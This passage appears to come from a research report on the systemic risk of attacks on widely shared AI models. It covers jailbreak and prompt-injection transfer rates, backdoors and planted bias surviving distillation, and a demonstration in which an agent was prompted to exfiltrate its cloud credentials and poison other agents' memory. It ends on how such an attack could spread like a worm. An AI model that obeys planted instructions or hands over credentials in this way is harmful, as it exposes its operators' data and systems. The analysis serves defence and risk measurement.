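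In the Cline case, the person who planted the instructions changed the report's title to "user error" within minutes, and the report and the account later disappeared. Bargury could reconstruct the attack only because an independent archive records public activity on GitHub, and no such archive exists for a private company's email assistant.

Companies' early statements are also unreliable. AWS, Salesloft and Cline all first gave accounts that were too reassuring and later corrected them, AWS within two days. A database that relies on the first news reports will understate such incidents unless somebody updates the entries.

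Incident databases can also include events that are not attacks. The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. One entry, *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), has an AI-generated summary of the exchange's claim that its AI tools had blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds. Counting every entry as an attack would wrongly include this company's report of its own security success.

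Harm is even harder to count than incidents. Reports on Nx give numbers of tokens and files, but not what it cost the victims to replace their credentials or what thieves did with the stolen code. Cryptocurrency thefts are an exception, because anyone can work out their value from the transfers on a public ledger. They are therefore prominent in any list of losses, while a leaked customer database that cost its owner just as much might have no figure.

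Victims of an attack often want it to look small, and vendors benefit if it looks large. The most trustworthy claims are those that outsiders can check and those that a company publishes against its own interest, such as Cline's admission that it deleted the wrong token.

### What the largest losses owed to AI

The Binance theft is by far the largest confirmed loss, and AI played a part in one step. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterward that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That may be true in general, but Segal's reading fits the published findings better, because they mention only Binance's own AI tool and no model belonging to the attackers.

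How much that one step mattered depends on whether the attackers could have reached the two wallet developers another way. They already had malware on one engineer's computer and five months' knowledge of the company. If they had no other route, the whole $6.3 billion depended on the AI tool. Otherwise, it only saved them some time. Either way, they also needed permission to run a script against the service that approves transfers, and a tighter limit on that permission might have stopped them whatever the tool did.

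The Drift thefts reached the most organisations because one supplier held tokens for hundreds of customers. They did not depend on a model's behaviour, and a conventional chat program with the same connectors would have exposed the same data. AI products may still make this kind of theft more common, because an assistant becomes more useful with each system it can reach, so companies have a reason to give it more tokens.

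The Bankrbot transfer depended on deceiving a model, and the Cline attack probably did too. Both did little damage. Bankrbot's permissions limited the loss to what was in the wallet. Cline's sorting agent, however, had a route to credentials that could be used to publish software to millions of developers, and the harm stayed small mainly because whoever stole the token chose to install something harmless.

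## Does one attack work against many different models?

When several products run on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try that flaw on all of them. When they run on different models, the attack has to transfer, meaning that an input built against one model also works on another. Counting the products built on a model gives a rough idea of the risk from a shared flaw, but transfer can only be measured by experiment.

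### Products built on the same model

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two organisations with separate technical teams, management and finances may still license the same model and so have the same blind spots. Buying assistants from two suppliers therefore gives little protection if both assistants are built on the same model.

An attack that works on one product may still fail on another that uses the same model, because products differ in their system prompts, permissions and filters. Even a single model's responses vary. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on the models they had originally worked against, many failed, though at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families.

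When a company fine-tunes an open model, the new version keeps many of the original's weaknesses, even though nobody else has it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on five tasks each, such as mathematics and coding. Their simulated attacker had the original model's weights but could not query the fine-tuned versions. The best method used the original model's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would survive fine-tuning, and steered the search towards those. With this method, between 62.6% and 89.0% of jailbreaks worked on both the original and its fine-tuned versions, depending on the model, compared with 9.4% to 39.6% for a standard gradient search on the original. All eight models are now old, and the test measured whether jailbreaks produced harmful answers, not whether they could hijack agents.

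### Why attacks transfer

Take again the simplified image classifier, in which 10,000 tiny pixel changes each added 0.0002 to the score and together moved it by 2. Suppose the attacker tries the same altered image on a second classifier that starts from the same score and has weights of the same size, but whose weights have the same sign at only 75% of the pixels. The change helps the attacker at 7,500 pixels and hurts at 2,500, so the score moves by:

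0.0002 × (7,500 − 2,500) = 1

That raises the probability of a wrong label from 27% to 50%, instead of to 73%. If the signs matched at only half of the pixels, as they would by chance, the score would not change. The more the two models respond to the same features, the better the attack works on the second model.

An attack that works against one language model may work against others for several reasons. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, with similar architectures and similar methods of teaching them to follow instructions. Many developers also use distillation, in which they train one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher).

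*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how models trained on the same data can make the same errors. If a training set contains no example of some rare case, every model trained on that set lacks the evidence to handle it. Suppose the case makes up one in 1,000 examples. A random training set of 1,000 examples will miss it 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 examples will miss it less than 1% of the time. Those odds are the same whether one model or ten are trained on the set.

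In the best-known demonstration of transfer between language models, from 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes, strings of largely meaningless text added to a harmful request, that would each work for many requests on several open models. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers could not see. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) notes that later attempts had mixed results, especially against models with heavy safety training.

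Angell and colleagues tried to work out when a jailbreak will transfer. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models and sampled ten answers to each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts internally:

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

G₁ is the set of pairs of prompts that the first model places close together, and G₂ is the corresponding set for the second model. A value of 1 would mean that the two models group the prompts identically. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the highly similar models and between some dissimilar ones, so a low similarity score does not guarantee safety.

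The researchers then made models more alike on purpose by training student models on their teacher models' answers to 52,000 harmless requests, which in one case raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks built on the student became more effective against the teacher. An attacker might therefore be able to build a practice copy of a commercial model without sending it a suspicious request, although the teachers in this experiment were all open models.

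### How well attacks transfer between recent models

Attacks that beat a resistant model usually work on weaker ones, but the reverse is much less common. Dziemian and colleagues found this when they reran 2,679 successful prompt injections on 15 models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for web-browsing agents, and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports it for jailbreaks of open models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tried to attack GPT-5 with injections built on small open models.

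| Source | From a more resistant or larger model | From a less resistant or smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 44–81% (Claude Opus 4.5 to each other model) | 0% (Qwen3 VL 235B to Claude Opus 4.5) |
| *It's a TRAP!* | 82.5% on average (GPT-5 to others) | 39.1% on average (DeepSeek-R1 to others) |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | 24% (20 or 70 billion parameters to 8 billion) | 2–4% (smaller models to 120 billion) |
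| Hofer and colleagues | Not tested | No useful transfer (4 billion parameters to GPT-5) |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but some of the high rates reflect weak targets. Across all source models, 53% of the attacks in the rerun succeeded against Qwen3 VL. The Opus figures also rest on only 44 attacks. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated transfer.

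Models' origins also seem to matter. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that attacks transferred between two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1, about 90% of the time in either direction on one set of questions. They transferred much less often to and from OpenAI's o4-mini.

One person can write attacks that work across many models and scenarios. The largest group of near-identical attacks in the competition contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant, and worked on 9 models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. These attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. In 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already described attacks that worked across models and tasks with minimal changes, so developers had some warning.

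Attackers can also reuse a method for generating attacks when the text of an attack doesn't transfer. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker model against one leading model, then used it on six others without further training and reported strong transferability. Because the attacker model writes new text for each target, a filter that blocks known attacks would offer limited protection.

Image attacks built on small open models can work against leading models, although other attacks built this way generally fail. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made barely visible changes to pictures so that a model would describe a different scene that they chose. They made these changes using three open image encoders (programs that turn an image into numbers a model can use), without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average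 against ten commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. It also got unsafe images past content moderation.

Two earlier methods that used the same three encoders succeeded only 36.2% and 44.0% of the time. The improvement came entirely from a better search, so a low transfer rate may only mean that nobody has found the right attack yet. The same could be true of text, but a jailbreak or injection has to overcome training designed to resist it, while an altered picture only has to change what the model perceives.

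### Shared mistakes and shared vulnerabilities

Language models often make the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% would be expected by chance) and 42% of the time on the other (13% by chance). Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the accurate models came from different companies.

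Other tests also found that different models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on seven of them at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

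This can affect people who depend on several models at once. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) if the employers' choices had been unrelated.

The leaderboard evidence doesn't show that one attack would fool all these models. Leaderboards use ordinary questions, but an attacker searches through a vast number of unusual inputs for something that works. Two models could give the same answers to every exam question and still have quite different weaknesses. Models also learn facts from similar text, but their resistance to attack depends heavily on how each developer trains them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored nearly the same on a test of graduate-level science, yet attacks in Dziemian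 and colleagues' competition succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini.

Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If a question's official answer is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same error. This might partly explain why more accurate models agree more often.

### How many attacks would break a whole group of models?

A better measure of shared vulnerability would count attacks directly. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose one. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool:

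SAR = k* / M

Here M is the number of models and k* is the smallest number of attacks that reaches the chosen share. A low value means a few attacks are enough, so the models have weaknesses in common.

Suppose a pool has six models. Attack A breaks models 1 to 3, attack B breaks models 3 to 5, and attack C breaks only model 6.

- Breaking all six models takes A, B and C, so the value is 3/6 = 0.5.
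- Breaking five-sixths of them takes A and B, so the value is 2/6 ≈ 0.33.
- Breaking half of them takes only A, so the value is 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

Ordinary success rates don't measure this. If each of the six models has exactly one weakness, an attacker who works on each model separately will break all six, whether they share the same weakness or have six different ones. But the systemic measure for the full pool is 0.17 in the first case and 1 in the second.

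Nobody can try every combination of inputs, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the number with a greedy procedure:

1. A program searches for one input that breaks as many models in the pool as possible.
2. It records that input and removes the broken models from the search.
3. It repeats the search on the remaining models. If no joint attack works, it attacks one of them individually.
4. It stops when it has broken the chosen share and divides the number of recorded inputs by the size of the pool.

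Taking the best-looking attack first can be wasteful. Suppose one attack breaks models 2 to 5, another breaks 1 to 3 and another breaks 4 to 6. The program starts with the attack that breaks four models and then needs both of the others, for a total of three, although the two smaller attacks would have been enough. The researchers prove a limit on this waste:

k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) · k*

In this formula, k̂ is the program's count, τ is the number of models it has to break, and α is the fraction of the best possible result that each search achieves. With six models and a perfect search (α = 1), the count can be at most about 2.8 times too high. Real searches are imperfect by an unknown amount and can miss attacks that exist. Both problems make the pool look safer than it is.

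#### The effect of distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used this procedure to test whether distillation makes models share more weaknesses. They tested two pools of models, one with five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other with eight models from five developers. They compared the original models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and then with versions trained further on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks were short suffixes added to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers counted a model as broken if a classifier judged its answer harmful.

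| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Six-model pool | Eight-model pool |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 | 5.408 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 4.072 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.728 | 3.824 |
| Total fall | 47% | 29% |

Breaking half of the models in a pool took even fewer attacks. The average fell from about 1.2 before distillation to 1.0 after both rounds for the six-model pool, and from about 2.0 to 1.4 for the eight-model pool.

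The number of attacks needed can also fall because each model has become easier to break, even if the models have not become more alike. This is a serious concern for the six-model pool because the original models had no safety training, and a model that answers a harmful request without any suffix counts as already broken. A test on ten smaller models partly addresses this concern. Training them on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reduced their individual robustness by 5.3%, but reduced their systemic robustness, measured at 85% of the pool, by 15.0%. Training 20 simple handwritten-digit classifiers on one teacher's labels had a similar effect, reducing their systemic robustness while their individual robustness held steady.

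It is harder to say whether the students inherit weaknesses from the teacher or learn them from the examples they share, but some planted behaviour does pass from teacher to student. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), a bias planted in a teacher appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's responses and 76.9% of the student's.

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether student models inherit a backdoor from their teacher or learn it from poisoned training data. The backdoor makes a model refuse requests that end in a rare string. The students trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. Some learned from a backdoored teacher, while others trained on the same prompts with a fixed refusal for those 150 and human-written answers for the rest. Llama and Gemma students without a teacher still refused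 87% to 93% of requests with the string, almost as often as those with one. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model, needed the teacher, refusing 95% of these requests with one and about 10% without. Replacing a compromised teacher may therefore achieve little if the developer keeps the poisoned prompts and answers.

#### From model pools to real disruption

The experiments on systemic robustness used open models, and the main attacks relied on access to their internal probabilities. An attacker usually lacks that access to a commercial model and would have to query it or reuse an attack built on another model. Text built on small models transfers poorly. Pools of six or eight models are also too small to represent the whole market. The paper is inconsistent about some details, naming both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as the source of the Claude reasoning.

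The experiments tested whether models would give harmful answers, not whether attacks would cause disruption, such as making office assistants leak email or stop working. Researchers could use the same method to measure disruption by replacing the harmful requests with prompt injections and counting how many agents carried them out.

Finally, the measure gives every model equal weight, even though some models support far more products than others. Suppose model 6 in the worked example supports 9,000 products and the other five support 200 each. Attacks A and B together break five-sixths of the models but can reach only 1,000 products, while attack C breaks only model 6 and can reach 9,000.

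## How does harm grow with the number of systems connected to one model?

An attack on a model that supports 9,000 products can do far more damage than an attack on one that supports 200, but not necessarily 45 times as much. Splitting an attack's reach into two parts, N and a, helps to explain why:

H = N × a × h × T

The direct harm from an attack is N × a × h × T, where N is the number of dependent systems connected to the model, a is the share of them on which the attack works, h is the average harm to each affected system per hour, and T is the containment time in hours. Suppose 10,000 firms use a model and an attack works on 60% of them. If each affected firm loses $50 an hour for six hours, the direct harm is $1.8 million.

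### Proportional, slower and faster growth

Harm grows in proportion to the number of connected systems if new customers are like the existing ones. A short outage of a chatbot that people use to draft advertisements probably comes close to this, since each extra customer loses about the same amount of work.

Harm grows more slowly than the number of customers when newer customers give the model fewer permissions or have better safeguards. Suppose the first 1,000 firms let their agents make payments, and an attack works on 60% of them, costing each affected firm $100 an hour. The next 9,000 firms only let their agents summarise documents, and the attack works on 10% of them, costing each affected firm $10 an hour. The early firms lose a total of $60,000 an hour and the later ones $9,000, so ten times as many customers means only 15% more harm. If the cautious firms had joined first, harm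 would have grown faster than the number of customers.

Harm also grows faster when the affected systems depend on each other. Suppose each clinic can send bills through any of three suppliers and has to stop only if all three fail. An attack that disables a random 10% of suppliers stops about 0.1% of clinics (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). An attack that disables 60%, six times as many suppliers, stops about 21.6% of clinics, which is 216 times as many.

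Switching to a backup can also spread the disruption. If a provider with 40% of the market fails and 70% of its customers switch to its rivals, the rivals' workload rises by about 47%. Rivals without that much spare capacity may fail to serve their existing customers. Trading agents built on similar models could amplify a fall in prices by all selling at once, an effect researchers have studied in simulated markets. An attack that copies itself between systems also grows faster, because *a* rises as the attack spreads.

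The formula leaves out this indirect harm, which could be much larger than the direct harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses as one mark of a systemic risk. The insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage leads to the loss of several trillion dollars of economic output. This would require the damage to set off an economic slowdown and insurers to withdraw cover at the same time. The ratio of lost output to direct damage is a judgement based on past crises, mainly the aftermath of the 11 September attacks, and nobody has measured it for AI.

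### What correlation changes

A shared weakness makes the number of systems that an attack compromises harder to predict, but it does not change the average. Let p be the chance that an attack compromises any one system, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the outcomes for any two systems. If ρ is 0, the outcomes are independent, and if ρ is 1, the attack compromises either every system or none.

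The expected number of compromised systems is Np. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that average, is:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each system adds p(1 − p) to the variance, plus ρ times that amount for each of the other N − 1 systems. With 10,000 systems, there are so many pairs that a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the variance.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 10,000 systems that each have a 1% chance of compromise, the results are:

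| Correlation (ρ) | Expected number compromised | Standard deviation | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | About 10 | Nearly always between 70 and 130 |
| 0.1 | 100 | About 315 | None in about half of attacks, more than 1,000 in about one in 40 |
| 1 | 100 | About 995 | None in 99% of attacks, all 10,000 in the other 1% |

(The variance alone does not fix the pattern in the middle row. Those figures assume that the attack's success rate varies from one attack to the next according to a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.)

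Insurers rely on large numbers of customers to make losses predictable. If outcomes are independent, covering a million systems instead of 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 10% of the expected number to 1%. At a correlation of 0.1, it stays at about 315% of the expected number however many systems the insurer covers. This helps explain why, according to Trout and colleagues, insurers cap AI policies at tens of millions of dollars and often exclude large outages at model providers.

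Correlation can also raise the average harm if systems depend on each other. In the clinic example, an attack that always disables 10% of suppliers stops 0.1% of clinics. An attack that disables 60% of suppliers one time in six, and none otherwise, also disables 10% on average, but it stops an average of 3.6% of clinics, 36 times as many.

Nobody has published a value of ρ for AI products in use. Systemic adversarial robustness, the measure in the previous section, counts the attacks needed to break a pool of models but does not give a correlation between products. Companies can't easily work out ρ themselves. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on AI in regulated firms, that a firm cannot see how many others rely on the same model.

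### Why more targets attract more attacks

The number of connected systems also affects how often people attack. An attacker usually pays a fixed cost, F, to develop an attack, and then a cost, c, for each target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each success brings in b, the expected profit is:

profit = N(pb − c) − F

If pb is greater than c, the attack is profitable once N exceeds F/(pb − c). If pb is less than c, it is never profitable, because each extra target adds to the loss.

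Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and $1 per target, works 1% of the time and earns $500 per success. The attacker makes an average of $4 per target before development costs, and breaks even at 12,500 targets. The attack loses $10,000 against a model with 10,000 customers and makes $350,000 against one with 100,000. A model's popularity can therefore increase both the harm per attack and the number of attacks. If doubling the number of customers doubles both, the expected annual harm quadruples.

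A provider can make the attack less profitable by lowering its success rate. Halving the rate to 0.5% raises the break-even point to about 33,000 targets, and below 0.2% the attack loses money at any scale. Large providers can also afford more defence, since a $10 million security team costs $1,000 per customer with 10,000 customers and $10 with a million. A provider that blocks the attack after the first few thousand attempts can also prevent the attacker from breaking even.

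So greater size could either increase or decrease the number of successful attacks. The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants money. A government or activist group that wants disruption may choose the most widely used model even if the attack loses money.

### Shared models, platforms and credentials

The best available figures on how many systems share a model are market shares. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025, so at least one of them would have had more than 29%. Trout and colleagues put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together at over 80% of deployments. They also say Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.

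Market share is a rough guide to N, because one company running a single product may spend more on a model than a thousand small firms combined. Trout and colleagues list the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers among the figures nobody systematically tracks, so their 80% is better read as an indication of market share than a count of agents.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that wide reliance on a few models creates "single points of failure". A vulnerability in one model could cause failures in healthcare, finance and education at the same time.

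Systems can be connected through more than the model itself:

| What they share | What an attack can reach | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Products built on the model, except those whose own safeguards block the attack | The provider, by changing the model or its filters |
| A platform | Systems on the same servers or under the same permissions, whichever model they use | The platform's operator, and customers who set their own permissions |
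| Credentials | Every account the stolen keys open, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts | Whoever issued the keys, by revoking them |

Hacker and colleagues put failures of a single model and failures of a single platform at the same level in their framework. The two need to be distinguished for repair, because switching to another model does not protect a company from a flaw in the platform both models run on.

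On 8 October 2026, the security company Zenity published a demonstration called AgentCorruption, which shows how far an attack can travel through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which AWS customers run their agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the demonstration in detail.

The researchers built a simple agent and asked it in an ordinary chat to fetch its own temporary AWS credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so, and the credentials worked on the researchers' own computer. The agent's role, or set of permissions, determined what they could do next. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so the researchers could download other agents' code, read private conversations, call internal agents and collect keys to connected services.

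The researchers could also write to the other agents' long-term memory. They planted instructions for each agent to check a web page the researchers controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the planted instructions remained in the agents' memory.

Only the first step depended on a model misbehaving. Cornelißen notes that the later steps follow a pattern cloud engineers have known for years, and that a narrow role would have confined the damage to one agent.

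The broad role also changes how harm grows. Suppose a tenth of a company's agents are open to the public, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of tricking each public agent. A company with 10 agents has 1 public agent, and a company with 100 agents has 10.

| Agents in the account | Expected number compromised, narrow roles | Expected number compromised, broad role |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
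| 100 | 0.1 | About 9.6 |

Having ten times as many agents multiplies the expected number compromised by ten with narrow roles and by nearly 96 with the broad role. The increase is larger with the broad role because the larger company has more public agents through which an attacker can enter, and each one leads to more agents. If all the public agents had exactly the same weakness, the extra entry points would not help the attacker, and the expected number compromised with the broad role would rise from 0.1 to 1, in proportion to the number of agents.

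Zenity claims that one prompt could have taken over AWS agents within one account and region, so headlines about "all" AWS agents can mislead. A single attack would not have crossed from one customer to another, and an attacker would have had to find a vulnerable public agent at each company. Many customers may have kept the default role, which would have let an attacker reuse the method, but no figure is available for how many did.

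AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability and told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". But from 14 February 2026 it gave newly deployed agents a stricter version of the service that issues credentials. Zenity had reported the broad role on 12 January, and found it unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September. Customers who used the default role were therefore exposed for between 161 and 260 days after the report.

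### The monoculture argument and the reply to it

Concern about shared weaknesses predates language models. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that Microsoft's dominance had become a security risk. Nearly all personal computers ran the same operating system, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere, and switching costs kept customers from leaving. They called this a monoculture, after a field of identical plants that a single disease can wipe out.

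Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can cause harm even without an attacker or a sudden failure. In their model, two employers hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own imperfect judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either employer. If both use the algorithm, the second employer has to take the next name on the same list, mistakes included, whereas its own judgement would add new information. They proved that each employer can be right to prefer the algorithm even though the two together would make better hires without it.

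Their theorem is about the quality of decisions, but a similar conflict arises in security. Suppose the best model has a 1% chance of a serious compromise in a year, and ten weaker models each have a 3% chance. Any one firm is safer with the best model. If 10,000 firms all choose it, an average of 100 are compromised each year, compared with 300 if they spread evenly over the weaker ones. But the chance that at least half the firms are compromised in the same year is 1% with the shared model and, if the ten models fail independently, about one in 185,000 with the weaker ones. Attacks that transfer between models would narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot.

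*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that as a few similar AI models take over decisions from many people, mistakes that would have been scattered become shared. Its example is a run of failures at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, which internal documents linked to AI-assisted software changes. This is weak evidence because the failures happened at one company and Amazon disputes that its AI tools were at fault.

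The best counterargument is that a provider can repair a model for all its customers at once, and companies whose products call the model over the internet get the repaired version without doing anything. Trout and colleagues think people underestimate this benefit, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives old flaws less time to accumulate. They also say that a provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. They offer no survey to support the claim about backups, and a backup helps only if the developer notices that something is wrong.

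#### A numerical test

Suppose 10,000 firms use one provider with a strong security team. An attack affects 60% of them, and the provider contains it in 6 hours:

10,000 × 0.6 × 6 = 36,000 firm-hours

Now suppose the same firms are spread over many smaller providers that take longer to respond. The attack reaches only 3,000 firms, but it affects 60% of those and lasts 48 hours:

3,000 × 0.6 × 48 = 86,400 firm-hours

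The concentrated market loses less than half as much, even though the attack affects 6,000 firms instead of 1,800. It would still lose less as long as the large provider contained the attack within 14.4 hours.

This result depends on harm building up hour by hour. If the attacker copies each firm's customer records in the first few minutes, a faster repair prevents very little of the harm, and the concentrated market has 6,000 victims instead of 1,800.

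It also assumes that everyone notices the attack immediately. Shelby describes how AI systems can degrade silently, giving prompt and well-formed answers that are increasingly wrong, while monitoring software reports that the service is healthy. The same could happen after an attacker corrupts a model. If detection takes D hours in both markets, the two losses are equal when:

6,000 × (D + 6) = 1,800 × (D + 48)

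This gives D = 12, so the concentrated market loses more if the corruption stays hidden for longer than 12 hours. If it stays hidden for ten days, the concentrated market loses about 1.48 million firm-hours and the divided one about 518,000. A large provider may notice sooner because it sees more traffic and hears from more customers, which would reduce the concentrated market's losses.

Finally, the comparison covers only one attack. If the large provider suffers successful attacks more than 2.4 times as often as the smaller ones, it loses its advantage even if it notices and repairs each one quickly.

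#### How fast providers repair things in practice

A provider that can repair every connected system centrally may still take months to do so. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within about a week, after users found it excessively flattering. AWS took more than five months to narrow AgentCore's default role, perhaps because it did not consider the role flawed. Cline left its vulnerable agent running for over five weeks after a private report, then removed it within 30 minutes of the details becoming public. A provider under obvious attack would presumably move as fast as Cline eventually did.

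Bengio and colleagues add that fixes are also delayed because changing a model after its release disrupts the organisations using it. A change that blocks an attack may also alter the answers that thousands of products depend on, so a provider with more customers risks disrupting more products. Companies that run their own copies of an open model must install the fix themselves and get little benefit from a fix the provider makes centrally.

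The central-repair argument is therefore convincing for outages and other failures that customers notice immediately, but much weaker for theft and hidden corruption, where most of the damage may be done before anyone starts a repair.

### The CrowdStrike accident as a yardstick

No attack on an AI model has yet disrupted thousands of organisations at once, so the best comparison is an accident involving ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

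CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix most of those that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, and the company reported about 97% of its Windows installations back online six days later. Even if the average machine was down for only 24 hours, the lost machine-hours were about 18 times what they would have been if every machine had recovered when CrowdStrike withdrew the update.

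The containment time in the harm formula should therefore run until the victims have recovered. A hosted model is easier to repair than the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, because it runs on the provider's machines. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI restored their services within hours. But if an agent has deleted files, saved false memories or leaked passwords, somebody has to repair the damage separately for each customer, as with CrowdStrike.

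The accident also shows that a count of machines can be a poor predictor of harm. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines failed, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, with an average of $143 million per affected airline and $6 million per affected manufacturer. If losses from an AI failure vary as widely, knowing which businesses rely on a model may be more useful than knowing how many do.

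Central repair can also spread harm. CrowdStrike delivered the fault through the same system it used to send protective updates quickly to all its customers. An attacker who gained control of a model provider's updates could reach all of that provider's customers in the same way.

### Measured and assumed quantities

Researchers have measured parts of the calculation for AI, but often for a single model or incident, while the formula requires a figure for a whole population of products.

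| Quantity | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Connected systems (N) | Approximate market shares of the largest providers | The number of products and agents that rely on each model |
| Share affected (a) | Attack success rates on particular models and test agents | The share of live products that one attack would affect |
| Harm per system-hour (h) | Estimated losses from accidents such as CrowdStrike's | The hourly loss when an AI product fails or turns against its user |
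| Containment time (T) | Lengths of outages, and how long some malicious packages stayed available | The time needed to find and remove hidden corruption in a popular model |
| Correlation (ρ) | How often attacks transfer between models | The correlation between live products |
| Attackers' costs and gains (F, c, b) | Proceeds of a few thefts | The cost of developing an attack and sending it to each target |

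Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated attacks that could in principle affect nearly all agents, such as universal jailbreaks, but that none has persisted or caused a major loss. This is some reassurance about the past few years, but it is weaker evidence about rare events. If the chance of disaster were 1% a year, there would still be about a 95% chance of five years without one.

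The share affected is probably the largest source of uncertainty in the direct harm. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.1% to 56.87%, depending on the attacker. In the example of 10,000 firms that each lose $50 an hour for six hours, those rates give a direct harm of $3,000 or $1.7 million. Trout and colleagues want insurers to map which agents depend on which providers. That would give a much better figure for N, but estimating a and ρ would require sending the same attack to many different live products and recording which fail together.

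## Can an attack spread by itself from one AI system to another?

In the AgentCorruption demonstration on Amazon's platform, the researchers planted instructions in other agents' memories themselves. If each agent had copied the instructions to the next one, the attack would have been a worm, which spreads from system to system without further help from the attacker. An attack on AI agents has to meet three conditions to do this:

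1. An agent that reads the planted instructions obeys them.
2. The instructions survive long enough for the agent to pass them on, for example in a file, a stored memory or a sent email.
3. The agent passes them on to other systems that obey them too.

An outbreak grows if each infected system infects more than one other, on average, before somebody cleans it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. Suppose an infected assistant exchanges messages with 10 others before its owner cleans it. It passes the instructions on in 20% of those exchanges, half of the recipients obey, and the instructions survive in half of those:

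R = 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

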